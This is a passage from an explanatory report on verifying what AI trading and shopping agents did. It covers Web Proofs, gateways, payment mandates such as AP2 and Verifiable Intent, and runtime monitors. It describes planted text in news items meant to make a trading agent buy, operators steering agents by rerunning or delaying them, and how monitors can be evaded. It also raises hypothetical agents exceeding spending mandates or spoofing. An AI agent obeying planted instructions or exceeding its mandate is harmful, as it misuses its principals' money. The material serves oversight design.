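| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

Model companies' servers usually don't keep a conversation between requests, so the agent sends the whole history each time. Requests grow from half a kilobyte at the start to about 47 KB by the 32nd message. The operator and the notary then have to prepare a larger encrypted channel and process more data. At that rate, requests would exceed the test notary's 64 KB limit after a little over 40 messages.

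The Web Proof added between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds to the first message and between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds to the 32nd, whichever model answered. The delay depends on the amount of text, so the proportional slowdown is greatest for fast models. Sonnet took 1.9 times as long as without a proof, and the smallest Mistral model took almost eight times as long. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically under three times, but by the 32nd message four of the five models exceeded that. The comparison slightly overstates the slowdown, because it compares a long request with a proof to a short request without one.

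The growth would have been worse with a single long-lived channel, which took 9.8 seconds to set up for six messages and couldn't carry more than those six. The researchers instead opened a new channel for each message and prepared the next one while the model was still answering, which cut the initial setup to about 1.5 seconds. Running the notary inside a TEE added another 12% to a session of 32 messages.

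All these tests used cloud machines with connections of about 5 gigabits a second and a delay of a few milliseconds to the notary. An operator running the agent at home would probably get results closer to TLSNotary's figures. An agent can keep its requests short by summarising older messages, as Grigor and colleagues suggest, or by starting a new conversation for each decision. If it summarises, an investigator also has to check whether the summary left out something important.

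### Companies between the agent and the model

Many agents reach models through a gateway, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. A Web Proof of that connection shows only the gateway's reply, which may differ from what the model company sent to the gateway. In the tests above, GPT-4o was available through a company called RedPill, so a proof of a GPT-4o session would name RedPill's server, not OpenAI's.

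*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a dishonest gateway can pass a request to a cheaper model, switch to a different one when the first fails, or alter the reply. It proposes running the gateway in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and allowing it to use only the providers and models that the customer has approved. At the end of each request, the gateway signs a record that links the route it took to the complete reply.

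*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a simpler gateway that forwards the contents of requests and replies unchanged. If a gateway rewrites them, an attestation shows that the rewriting program ran but not that the model company received the customer's exact words. A gateway that only forwards is also easier to inspect, because it needs much less code.

Ordinary Web Proofs don't work well when the gateway has to assemble the request itself. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), existing methods either let the gateway read the text, can't combine several pieces of hidden text into one request, or require a proof about the whole exchange that takes a great deal of computation. *TrustedARI* proposes a protocol that gives the agent and the gateway separate roles in the session.

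### Servers that sign their own answers

This would be simpler if the model company signed its replies, because anyone could then check them later without a notary. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that the company sign only the parts of a reply that determine what the agent does. Honest gateways often reformat replies, which would invalidate a signature over the full text but need not change those parts. *AEX* (2026) extends the usual interface for chat models with signed evidence that ties a request to its reply. Its developers tested it with a simulated model service. Both proposals require model companies to change their systems, whereas an operator can use Web Proofs without asking them.

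Signatures also allow some private proofs that would otherwise be impossible. Suppose a fund wants to prove that its secret portfolio is worth over $1 million at a price service's current prices. If the service doesn't sign its answers, a sceptical verifier has to ask the service about the same tokens, and so learns what the fund holds. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can avoid this kind of problem in every case.

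Their proof uses a secret w of m bits and an outside source f that answers questions at random but always gives the same answer to the same question. The secret is valid if:

the first bit of f(w ‖ i) is 0, for every i from 1 to m

A cheat can pick any w, pretend that the source's answers about w all begin with 0, and run the honest prover's program on these invented answers. The messages look exactly like those of an honest prover who holds a valid secret. The verifier can discover the fraud only by asking the source about w, so any verifier that reliably catches cheats will also learn an honest prover's secret. This is true even if the verifier has much more time than the original calculation took.

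If the source signs its answers, the verifier doesn't need to query it again. Chiesa and colleagues show that every calculation of this kind can then have a zero-knowledge proof, if secure hash functions exist. The signer sees the questions, and the verifier has to trust it to sign only genuine answers. The impossibility result is about calculations in general, so a particular one may still be easy to prove privately. If a price service doesn't sign its answers, a notary or TEE proxy can sign them instead, but the verifier then has to trust the notary or proxy too.

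### Which model is behind the name?

VeriTrade's identity document names the model "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001". A Web Proof shows that Anthropic's server received a request for that model and returned a certain reply, but not which weights produced the reply. Anthropic could run a compressed version to save money or change the model without changing its name, and every Web Proof would still be valid. VET assumes that Anthropic does neither.

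That may be enough for the cooperative's dispute, because the model company has little reason to care about the token's price and so, unlike the operator, is not a suspect. The assumption is weaker if the question is whether the customer got the model it paid for, because the company then has something to gain.

The company could use a proof of inference to show that the claimed model produced the output. In 2025 Grigor and colleagues rejected such proofs as too slow, citing one that took about 15 seconds for a network of 61,000 weights. The newer systems in the previous section handle models with billions of weights, and FlashProve can keep the weights secret. VET could use one of these systems to verify the core without changing the rest of its design, but the company would have to produce the proofs.

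A commitment to secret weights shows only that the same model answered each time. It becomes more useful if an independent auditor tests the model and confirms that the tested weights match the commitment. The cooperative would then know, without seeing the weights, that the auditor's results apply to the model that chose its trades.

### Valid proofs of corrupted decisions

Certified data can still be false, like the $140 price in the previous section. If the price service itself reports $140, the TEE proxy certifies the reply and the trace is fully consistent, but the agent still buys 400 units because of a false price. Allen and colleagues use the term "oracle" for a system that delivers outside data with evidence of its source, and note that the source's reputation is often a good guide to whether the data is right.

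Comparing several sources helps when the data is numerical. Many blockchain oracles use a committee of computers that fetch data separately, sometimes from different places, and discard outliers. If five services report $99, $100, $100, $101 and $140, the middle value is $100. This protects against one faulty service, but not against a trader who moves the real market price that all five report.

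Text is harder to check because a news item or market description can contain a sentence meant to make a trading agent buy, and a notary or proxy will certify that sentence along with the rest of the page. If the agent runs in a TEE, the attestation would be the same whether or not the model acted on the planted text, because the text arrives through the program's normal inputs and an unaltered program will pass it to the model. *TessPay* (2026), a system that releases an agent's payment only after verifying its work, nevertheless suggests that running the agent in a TEE makes such attacks much harder to carry out undetected.

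The certificates are still useful after such an attack because they preserve exactly what the agent read and which server sent it. If the cooperative found a planted instruction in a certified news item just before the 400-unit order, it would have good reason to look for an author other than the operator. Without a certificate, the operator could have added the text to the log afterwards as an excuse.

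VET could help expose some of the incidents that Grigor and colleagues describe. Developers have posed as their own agents for financial gain, and others allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or approve salary payments. A message that a developer typed by hand would have no valid trace.

*Rewriting the Response Path* cites the compromise of LiteLLM, a tool that many developers use to connect programs to models, as an example of the damage that someone who controls a relay can do. The damage in that case came from malicious code in the software package, not from altered replies. Such code on an operator's machine could steal a wallet key while every exchange with the model remained genuine, so Web Proofs of those exchanges would not reveal the theft. If the program that the cooperative approved already contained the malicious package, the program's attestation would still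 match.

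## Can an operator prove that it did not steer the agent?

An operator can hold a valid proof for every step of a trade and still have chosen the trade. It could have run the agent ten times and kept only one answer, or started it when the agent was bound to buy. To clear itself in the cooperative's dispute, the operator would have to prove that no person chose the 400-unit order, that it discarded no runs, and that no undisclosed account gained from the order.

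### People behind supposedly autonomous agents

In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The app promised to complete a purchase on any shopping site with a single tap, and Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly by telling investors that AI did the work. The indictment alleges that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*).

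When prospective investors asked questions, Saniger told them that the system succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), an alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the real rate and prioritized investors' orders so that they would go through smoothly. An investor who tried the app would therefore have learned little. Even a cryptographic proof that AI had completed the investor's purchase would not have helped, because Saniger's claim was about nearly all purchases.

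These are still allegations. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and is free on a $250,000 bond. As of June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September, and the court had set a status conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. In a similar case, a California jury found that Japheth Dillman, founder of the cryptocurrency startup Block Bits, had deceived investors by falsely claiming that its automatic trading platform was running, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. The evidence included testimony from his co-founder, who had made a plea agreement.

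The evidence is weaker for the incidents in the previous section, in which developers posed as their own agents. Grigor and colleagues cite only posts on the social network X as evidence of these incidents.

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, shows how hard it is to tell from the outside. Security researchers found its database unprotected, and the data showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents it claimed. Anyone could also use the exposed system to post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. Most agents woke up on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li measured how regular each account's posts were:

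irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a coefficient of about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

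Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the main check on the method was an outage after which operators had to log their agents in again. Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first, but attributes a later rise in regular posting to scheduled agents returning before the humans did. These two claims conflict, so the outage does little to confirm the method. An operator could also defeat the test by typing prompts every four hours. The test would be useless in the cooperative's case, because an agent that reacts to prices trades at irregular times even if nobody steers it.

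People also influence agents openly. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a Moltbook agent as more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor, because its owner's configuration files determine what it believes and how it communicates. The cooperative's mandate is also a legitimate form of human influence. The operator steers the agent if it influences a decision in a way the approved configuration doesn't allow.

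### A genuine output is not an autonomous one

VET, the framework for certifying each of an agent's exchanges, separates two goals. The one it achieves is authentication. An order is authentic if:

there exists a valid trace of the agent in which the order appears

A verifier who accepts the proof knows that at least one genuine run produced the order. Grigor and colleagues call the other goal "host-independent autonomy". It requires that a verifier can authenticate every output it sees, and that the operator cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means, such as suppressing results or manipulating their timing. This goal covers everything the operator did, including the runs it never showed anyone.

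The researchers call this second goal "aspirational". The 2025 workshop paper by Grigor and colleagues was titled *Proofs of Autonomy*, but the later paper claims only authentication. It assumes that the operator can see the agent's outputs before the verifier does, and can delay, reorder or withhold them.

### Discarded runs

Suppose the model answers "buy" in 20% of runs on the same input, and the operator wants it to buy. The operator reruns the agent until "buy" comes up and then deletes the other answers. If it allows itself n runs, its chance of success is:

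1 − 0.8^n

| Runs allowed | Chance of at least one "buy" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

The resulting order meets VET's definition because a genuine run of the approved agent produced it, even though the six earlier runs returned "hold". VeriTrade took 5.8 seconds for each certified decision, so ten runs would take about a minute, or a few seconds if the operator ran them in parallel over separate connections.

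The cooperative can look for this by running the model many times on the recorded input. If "buy" comes up in 20% of those runs, an operator that wanted that answer and allowed itself ten runs would be about 4.5 times as likely to get it as one that ran the agent once. A "buy" order is therefore some evidence of rerunning, but an honest operator would also get one 20% of the time. The method works better over many decisions. In 50 such decisions, an honest operator would get about 10 purchases, and one that always allowed itself ten runs would get about 45. An operator that reruns the agent for only one important trade would probably escape detection.

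### Delay, replay and choosing the moment

An operator can also steer the agent without discarding anything. Suppose the agent decides at 10:00 to buy 400 tokens, and the operator plans to sell its own tokens at 10:20. The operator could hold the order back until 10:19 to support the price just before its sale. The decision and the signature would both be genuine. Because the operator sees the decision first, it could also buy tokens for itself before sending the order.

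An operator can steer an agent by choosing when to run it, even if the model has no randomness. If the agent buys whenever the price is below $100, and the price moves between $99 and $101 all morning, the operator can control whether the agent buys by choosing when to start it. Every input is still genuine, and the agent always gives the same answer to the same input.

Replay means presenting an old decision as a new one. To rule it out, a verifier needs evidence of when the run happened. If the input contains a random number that a public service released at 10:00:00, and an outside service timestamped the output at 10:00:20, the run must have happened between those times. The exchange or wallet also has to reject a second copy of the same order. Even with these checks, an operator could fit three runs of 5.8 seconds into the 20 seconds, which would give it a 49% chance of getting its "buy".

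### Fixing the run in advance

The operator can give up most of these choices by committing to them before it knows what the agent will do. For the cooperative's agent, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before trading starts, the operator publishes hashes of the program and the prompt, a commitment to the model, a list of data sources, and a schedule with one run every half hour.
2. At 9:59 it fetches the prices, assembles the input for the next run and publishes a commitment to it.
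3. At 10:00 a public beacon releases a random number. The program hashes this together with the agent's identifier and the scheduled time, and uses the result as the model's seed.
4. The agent runs, and the operator publishes the result, even if the decision was to do nothing.

A beacon is a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. Grigor and colleagues suggest Drand, where several organisations jointly generate each number so that no single member can predict or choose it.

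With the model, input and seed fixed, all ten runs give the same answer, so the operator's chance of getting "buy" falls from 89% back to 20%. The steps must happen in this order, because an operator who could still edit the input after 10:00 could add a space or fetch the price a second later, and each change would produce a new random answer. Trying ten versions of the input would bring its chance back to about 89%.

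The seed helps only if the model gives reproducible answers. An operator running an open model can arrange this, subject to the rounding problems described earlier. A company that sells access to its own model may not let customers set the seed, or may not guarantee reproducible answers. In that case, a notary could refuse to certify more than one session for each scheduled run. But the operator could still privately try different wordings of the agent's notes until it found one that produced "buy" nine times in ten, then use it in the official run. To prevent this, the rules for writing the input have to leave the operator no choice of wording.

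Those rules also help against hidden instructions. A verifier who can see the whole input can trace each passage to the approved prompt, a certified reply from a data source, or something the model wrote earlier. Any other passage came from the operator. This doesn't catch an operator who posts "large buyers are about to enter" on a public page that the agent reads, because the certificate wouldn't show who wrote the post.

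A schedule makes a missing result visible, but the operator can blame a network failure. If the cooperative tolerates failures in 2% of runs and there are 48 runs a day, the operator can suppress about one decision a day without breaking the agreement. If the agreement lets the operator repeat a failed run, the repeat must use the same input and seed. Otherwise the operator can claim a failure when it dislikes a decision and run the agent again to try for the one it wants.

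Fixed times suit an agent that checks a treasury every half hour, but an agent that has to react to a sudden fall in price can't wait for the next run. The operator could instead commit to a trigger, such as a 1% price change reported by a named service. The operator then can't choose when the agent runs, unless it can move the price itself.

### Counters and sealed decisions

The program numbers each run with a counter that nobody can turn back. It raises the counter before it calls the model and includes the number in the signed result. If an operator reruns the agent ten times and shows only the last answer, the cooperative sees the number jump from 40 to 50 and knows that nine results are missing. The counter, like the agent's memory, has to be stored where the operator can't restore an older copy, for instance in special hardware or on a blockchain.

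The missing numbers don't show what the discarded answers were, and some could be from crashes. An operator could also start ten copies of the agent, each with its own counter at 41, and show only one. The counter must therefore be tied to the wallet key, with only one copy of the program able to use that key at a time. Even then, it counts only runs of the official program, so it misses rehearsals on another machine.

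Another remedy is to hide each decision from the operator until it's too late to discard it. If the agent runs in a TEE and sends its orders to the exchange over an encrypted connection, the operator can cut the connection but doesn't know which decisions it is blocking. If it blindly blocked half of all decisions, about 20% of the rest would still be purchases.

The operator may still be able to guess the agent's decision. If the agent contacts the exchange only when it wants to trade, the operator can infer a trade from any message to the exchange, so the program should send a message of the same size after every run. The operator may also own the account with the model company and be able to read the agent's requests and the answers there.

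### Exclusive control of an account

These measures concern the agent's own runs, but a person who can log in to its account can bypass the agent and use the account directly. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. It gives the example of Truth Terminal, an AI persona on X whose operator copied its answers and posted them by hand. Readers had no way to check whether the operator copied them faithfully.

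Members of Nous Research and the Teleport/Flashbots team tried to solve this with an agent called TEE_HEE, which had its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet. Creating a wallet key inside a TEE was easy. Securing the X account was harder because people can get into it in several ways. The program in the TEE first took over an email account, checked that it had no recovery options, and set a new password. It then changed the X account's password, linked the account to that email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. The TEE issued an attestation containing the account's name only after these steps were complete.

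If the program worked as described, the developers could not post as the agent for seven days, after which the program released the passwords to them as a safety measure. They could still switch the machine off, and X and the email provider could presumably have reset the passwords. The agent got its answers through a gateway, OpenRouter, which the developers trusted to run the stated model.

An operator would have a similar problem with an account at an exchange or broker. It would need to remove every login and access key except the agent's, and the exchange or broker would have to agree not to restore the operator's access over the phone.

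### Selected track records

An operator can also discard whole agents. Suppose it starts 1,024 agents that guess at random whether a price will rise or fall each day. The chance that a given agent is right ten days in a row is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the operator can expect one of them to do it. The operator then shows that agent to investors and deletes the other 1,023. Every prediction in the surviving agent's record has a valid timestamp and proof, and the record looks like evidence of skill.

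For a single agent chosen in advance, seven correct guesses in a row would be enough to make luck less than 1% likely. With 1,024 agents, it takes 17:

1,024 ÷ 2^17 ≈ 0.8%

An investor can make this correction only if they know how many agents there were. VET can't establish that number, because an operator can create 1,024 identities by changing one word in each agent's identity document.

The investor could ignore the past record and watch the chosen agent for another ten days. If the agent is guessing, it will be right about five times. This works because the operator has already picked the agent, but for a strategy that trades once a month, ten more results would take about ten months.

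The other remedy is to register every agent and account before trading starts. If the operator has registered all 1,024 agents, an investor can see the 1,023 that failed. But the operator could register each agent under a different name or, if it controls the register, list only the successful agent's account.

### Who can show that nothing is missing?

A valid trace proves that a run took place, but to prove that no other run or account exists, a verifier needs a complete list of places where one could be.

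Checking such a list is easy. If an exchange publishes the root of a Merkle tree with its account numbers in order, it can prove that accounts 117 and 120 are next to each other, so accounts 118 and 119 aren't on the list. This doesn't prove that the list is complete, or that the operator has no account at another exchange. A proof of absence covers only a defined set of accounts, and someone other than the operator has to ensure that the set is complete.

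A trading venue can list every order an account placed on its own market and every account opened there in the operator's name, since all orders must pass through its system. If the cooperative's token trades on five exchanges, all five would have to provide these lists. On a decentralised exchange, anyone can create new accounts for free without giving a name, so no list of the operator's accounts can be complete.

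A custodian that holds all the cooperative's tokens and must approve every sale can confirm that the agent made no other sales that day. But it knows nothing about the operator's own tokens, which are the ones that matter if the operator was trying to profit from a higher price.

Identity checks limit how many accounts one person can open unnoticed. Moltbook had about 88 agents for each human account, and nothing stopped one person from creating more. A broker that checks identity documents would make it much harder to open 1,024 accounts, but it would not catch an account held by the operator's brother or by a company the operator secretly controls.

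The cooperative's operator took none of these measures beforehand, so it can only ask others for their records. The model company's usage log is probably the most useful. If the log lists a single request just before the 400-unit order, the operator probably didn't rerun the agent, unless it used a second account with the same company. If the log lists ten requests with the same input within a minute, the operator will have to explain the other nine answers.

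## Did the agent stay within what it was authorised to do?

Suppose the records show that the agent placed all three orders in the cooperative's dispute without the operator's involvement. The cooperative may still object that it never authorised them. A verifier then has to compare the orders with the principal's intent, meaning what the cooperative asked for when it wrote the mandate. A later section covers the agent's intent, meaning its aim in placing the 400-unit order.

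Payment companies sell products, such as Verifiable Intent and Intent Intelligence, that record the principal's intent. A valid record could show that the cooperative let its agent spend $50,000 a day, but not why the agent offered to spend $40,000 on tokens the cooperative didn't want.

### How a signed mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires an agent to show the merchant and the payment companies a signed mandate before it can buy anything. The customer approves this mandate on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model.

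If the customer is present, the purchase goes as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a statement of its contents and price.
2. The trusted surface shows the customer the basket and the payment. The customer confirms, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The surface signs a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the payment companies. Both contain a hash of the merchant's statement, which links them.
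4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and issues a token for the purchase.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the basket and takes the payment. The merchant and its payment processor then return signed receipts.

If the customer will be absent, they approve limits instead of a basket. These limits go into an "open" mandate, which names the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate with the final details, and the merchant and payment companies check both signatures and every limit that concerns them. In the example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to one shop within an hour, and the agent signs a payment of $199 thirteen seconds later. The matching checkout mandate allows one pair of gold trainers, identified by a product code.

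AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows the company that provides the agent to show the customer the terms and sign the mandate with the company's key instead of the customer's. This is simpler to set up, but the merchant has to trust the company's word that the customer agreed.

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, in March 2026. Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), has up to three layers of signatures. First, a credential provider certifies the key on the customer's device for about a year. The device then signs either a final purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, valid for 24 hours to 30 days. If the device signed limits, the agent adds a third signature when it buys something, valid for about five minutes.

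American Express published Intent Intelligence on 13 October 2026. According to ABC Money, a program first records the customer's instructions and limits, such as a merchant and a maximum budget, and the customer approves them. The system then creates an identifier and a "Proof of Intent Token". The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential that replaces the card number at checkout. American Express can then compare the purchase with what the customer approved.

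| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | Intent Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer present | Customer or agent's provider signs the final purchase | Customer's device signs the final purchase | Customer approves the instructions |
| Customer absent | Customer or provider signs limits, agent signs the purchase | Customer's device signs limits, agent signs the purchase | Customer approves instructions and limits beforehand |
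| Merchant receives | Basket, relevant limits and a payment token | Basket and relevant limits | A payment credential |
| Payment side receives | Amount, payee and relevant limits | Amount, payee and relevant limits | The approved instructions, before the purchase |

AP2 and Verifiable Intent both use selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal some parts of a signed mandate and hide the rest behind hashes. A shop can check that it is on the list of approved merchants without seeing the others. The spending limit goes to the payment side, so a shop normally won't learn that a customer who was offered trainers for $150 would have paid $200. If the shop also processes its own payments, it may see the limit.

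### What is in use

Agents have made few purchases under these schemes so far. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent bought a cup of coffee in a live transaction with Verifiable Intent in November 2026. The Paypers' *Lobster.cash and Mastercard enable AI agent card payments* reports that Santander, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, DBS and UOB had deployed Mastercard's wider Agent Pay service, which is meant to carry these records, by April. American Express told Digital Commerce 360 in October that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample agents that developers can run, but the payment companies in them are simulated. Google and Mastercard have given their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards, to develop further.

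An agent can also buy things without a signed mandate, for example by typing a stored card number into a shop's website, and the bank may not know that an agent was involved. In October Mastercard began US tests of a score that estimates how likely it is that an agent made a given payment (The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay*). A bank can use such a score to decide whether to approve a payment, but it is not evidence of what the customer allowed.

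### Approved wording and actual wishes

In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, introduces the Verifiable Intent specification by asking how anyone knows that an agent is doing exactly what its customer asked. The specification is meant to provide evidence only that the agent acted within the scope the customer delegated.

This scope can differ from what the customer wants because, in AP2, the agent drafts the mandate. If the customer asks for running shoes and the agent writes the code for golf shoes in the mandate, a hurried customer may approve the mistake. The signature would be genuine, and the golf shoes would match the mandate. AP2 therefore describes a verified mandate as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties "saw".

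Some of a customer's instructions are recorded in fields that no program enforces. Verifiable Intent separates limits that a machine checks, such as amount, payee and merchant, from descriptions such as brand, colour and size. In one of its examples, a customer asks for "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse", and a program can check the price and the shop. If the customer had also asked for a red racket and the agent bought a blue one, the check would still pass unless the mandate listed acceptable product codes.

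Even numerical limits can be misread. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, and its worked example writes $200 as 20000. But the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number. A program that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times too much, and the customer's signature would still be valid.

### The cooperative's mandate as rules

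AP2's standard rules cover shopping and have no minimum price for sales. Developers can add new kinds of rule if they define the format and a procedure for checking it. The cooperative's mandate could become the following three tests, which a program runs before each order:

units sold today + units in this sale ≤ 50

price of this sale ≥ $100

spent today + open buy orders + this buy order ≤ $50,000

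If the agent made no other trades that day, the disputed orders give these results:

| Action | Units sold | Money spent or set aside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to buy 400 at $100 | 0 | $40,000 | Passes |
| Cancel that order | 0 | $0 | Passes |
| Sell 40 at $101 | 40 | $0 | Passes |

The agent therefore kept its mandate, but the regulator's suspicion of spoofing remains.

Writing the tests also exposes choices that the original wording left open. The third test counts an order from the moment the agent places it. If it counted only completed purchases, the agent could have two orders for 400 units open at once and spend $80,000 if both went through. The word "day" is ambiguous too. With a limit that resets at midnight, the agent could sell 50 units at 23:59 and another 50 two minutes later. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent that but also stop the agent from selling 50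 units on Monday afternoon and 50 on Tuesday morning, which the cooperative may have meant to allow.

### "Get a good price"

Suppose the mandate also included the instruction "get a good price". AP2 requires a program to treat any rule it doesn't recognise as failed, which can send the purchase back to the customer for approval. To automate the check, the cooperative has to define "good".

The cooperative could require each sale to be within 1% of the best offer on five named exchanges at that moment. If the best offer was $101.20, a sale at $101 would pass because it was 0.2% lower. But if the price rose to $108 an hour later, the cooperative might think a good agent would have waited. A rule that compared the sale with later prices would penalise the agent for failing to predict them. Fees, the size of the order and how soon the cooperative needed the money also affect whether $101 was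 a good price.

A price test could even favour manipulation. If the 400-unit order misled buyers and pushed the market from $100 to $101, the agent's sale would score better than one at the undisturbed price.

The cooperative could ask a language model to judge each sale, since a model can weigh such considerations together. The model's judgment might be useful as a review, but two models could disagree, and a persuasive note from the trading agent might sway either of them. AP2 doesn't allow this approach for mandates, which must be validated in deterministic code that always gives the same answer to the same input.

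Vague instructions also make refunds difficult for American Express. In April 2026 it announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by errors of registered agents. *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms, which cover purchases that deviate from the instructions the cardholder approved. The cardholder must first try to return the item where possible. Claims may fail if the purchase intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", and the company gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. The protection is for US credit cards, and in October the company still described it as a future service.

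This excludes many of the requests people would most want an agent's help with. Someone who already knows the product code, the shop and the price has little left to delegate. A customer can get more protection by asking for "a hotel rated above 4.5, within a kilometre of the station, for under $200" instead of "the best hotel". They would then have a claim if the agent booked one for $260, but not if it booked one that met those conditions but was above a nightclub.

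### Blocking an order or checking it later

A verifier can run the cooperative's three tests after the trade, or a wallet can run them before it signs. A later check takes few resources and can use information that wasn't available at the time, but it needs complete records, and the money may already be gone.

A wallet contract, a type of smart contract, can run the tests before each sale. Every computer that maintains the blockchain repeats them, so the operator can't skip them unless the contract has a bug or someone can replace it.

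An allowlist restricts where the money can go. If the contract sends tokens only to the cooperative's account at one exchange, a hijacked agent can't send them to a stranger. But once the tokens arrive, the contract no longer controls them, so the exchange has to enforce the remaining limits, for instance by giving the agent a key that can trade but not withdraw.

Card networks can apply limits in the same way. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026 for businesses whose agents buy from other machines. A business sets a spending limit and specifies what its agents may buy, and the network enforces both when an agent pays. Antom, a payments company, has completed a pilot of the system in Singapore.

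Strict limits can also cause losses. If the token's price collapsed, the cooperative might want to sell far more than 50 units, and the contract would block the sale. The contract could let two of the cooperative's officers approve an exception, but somebody would have to reach them in time.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's actions and stopping the program before it breaks one. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the actions so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

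Schneider showed that the rule must meet three conditions. It has to be possible to judge each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other runs. Any violation has to show up after a finite number of actions. And nothing the program does later can repair a violation. If P(τ) means that the sequence of actions τ obeys the rule, the last condition is:

if P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ

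Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. The cap of 50 units is one, because once the agent has sold more than 50, no later action can undo the breach. The monitor can therefore block the sale that would exceed the cap.

A monitor that can only block actions can't precisely enforce a rule that the treasury must hold at least 1,000 units at the end of the day. If the agent starts with 1,020 and sells 40, it holds 980, but the sale doesn't yet break the rule because the agent could buy back 20 before midnight. If it doesn't, the rule is broken when the day ends, and there is no action at that point for the monitor to block. The cooperative could instead require the agent to hold at least 1,000 units at all times, which a monitor can enforce, but this would block some harmless sales. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors can enforce more rules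 if they can also insert or suppress actions. Such a monitor might buy the missing 20 units itself at 23:55, if anyone was selling.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by blocking actions? |
|---|---|
| Sell at most 50 units a day | Yes |
| Never sell below $100 | Yes |
| Hold at least 1,000 units at the end of the day | No, because the agent can repair a shortfall later |
| Ignore the operator's private trading plans | No, because it depends on what the agent would have done without them |
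| Never place an order you mean to cancel | No, because the same actions can be honest or dishonest |

The last rule is the regulator's ban on spoofing. An honest dealer and a spoofer can both place an order for 400 units, cancel it and sell 40. A monitor that checks only these actions has to allow both traders or block both.

The cooperative could use a substitute, such as refusing any sale in the ten minutes after cancelling a buy order more than five times as large. This would probably have blocked the disputed sale. It would also block a sale by a dealer who cancelled because the market moved, and a spoofer could get around it by waiting eleven minutes or by placing an order for 200 units instead of 400.

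### Why a limit on one account isn't enough

Suppose the cooperative has two wallets, each with its own cap of 50 units a day, and the agent sells 45 from each. Each wallet's monitor permits the sale, but the total sold is 90 units. The cap on the whole treasury is still a safety property, but neither monitor can enforce it because neither records all the sales.

The cooperative could cap each wallet at 25 units. The total could then never exceed 50, but one wallet couldn't sell 40 units even on a day when the other sold nothing. Alternatively, both wallets could check a shared counter. The counter would have to handle one request at a time, because two simultaneous requests to sell 30 units could otherwise both be approved before either sale was counted.

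AP2 has this weakness with budgets, which it tracks separately for each open mandate. A customer who signs two mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has allowed the agent to spend $2,000. To prevent duplicate purchases, AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this is an instruction to the agent, which a faulty agent could ignore. The credential provider could catch a duplicate payment if it handled both requests, but probably not if the agent used two providers.

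Dakota, a payments company, describes a similar problem with lists of payees. If an agent may pay each of five suppliers up to $200, it can spend $1,000 in total. Adding a sixth supplier raises the total to $1,200, even though the limit for each supplier is still $200. Dakota therefore requires an overall limit on the amount or number of payments before anyone can add a payee.

A shared counter also misses any account that the cooperative doesn't know about, including the operator's own.

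### Who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate?

Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend at most $300 on a racket, and it spends $900. In the US, the outcome depends first on how the agent paid.

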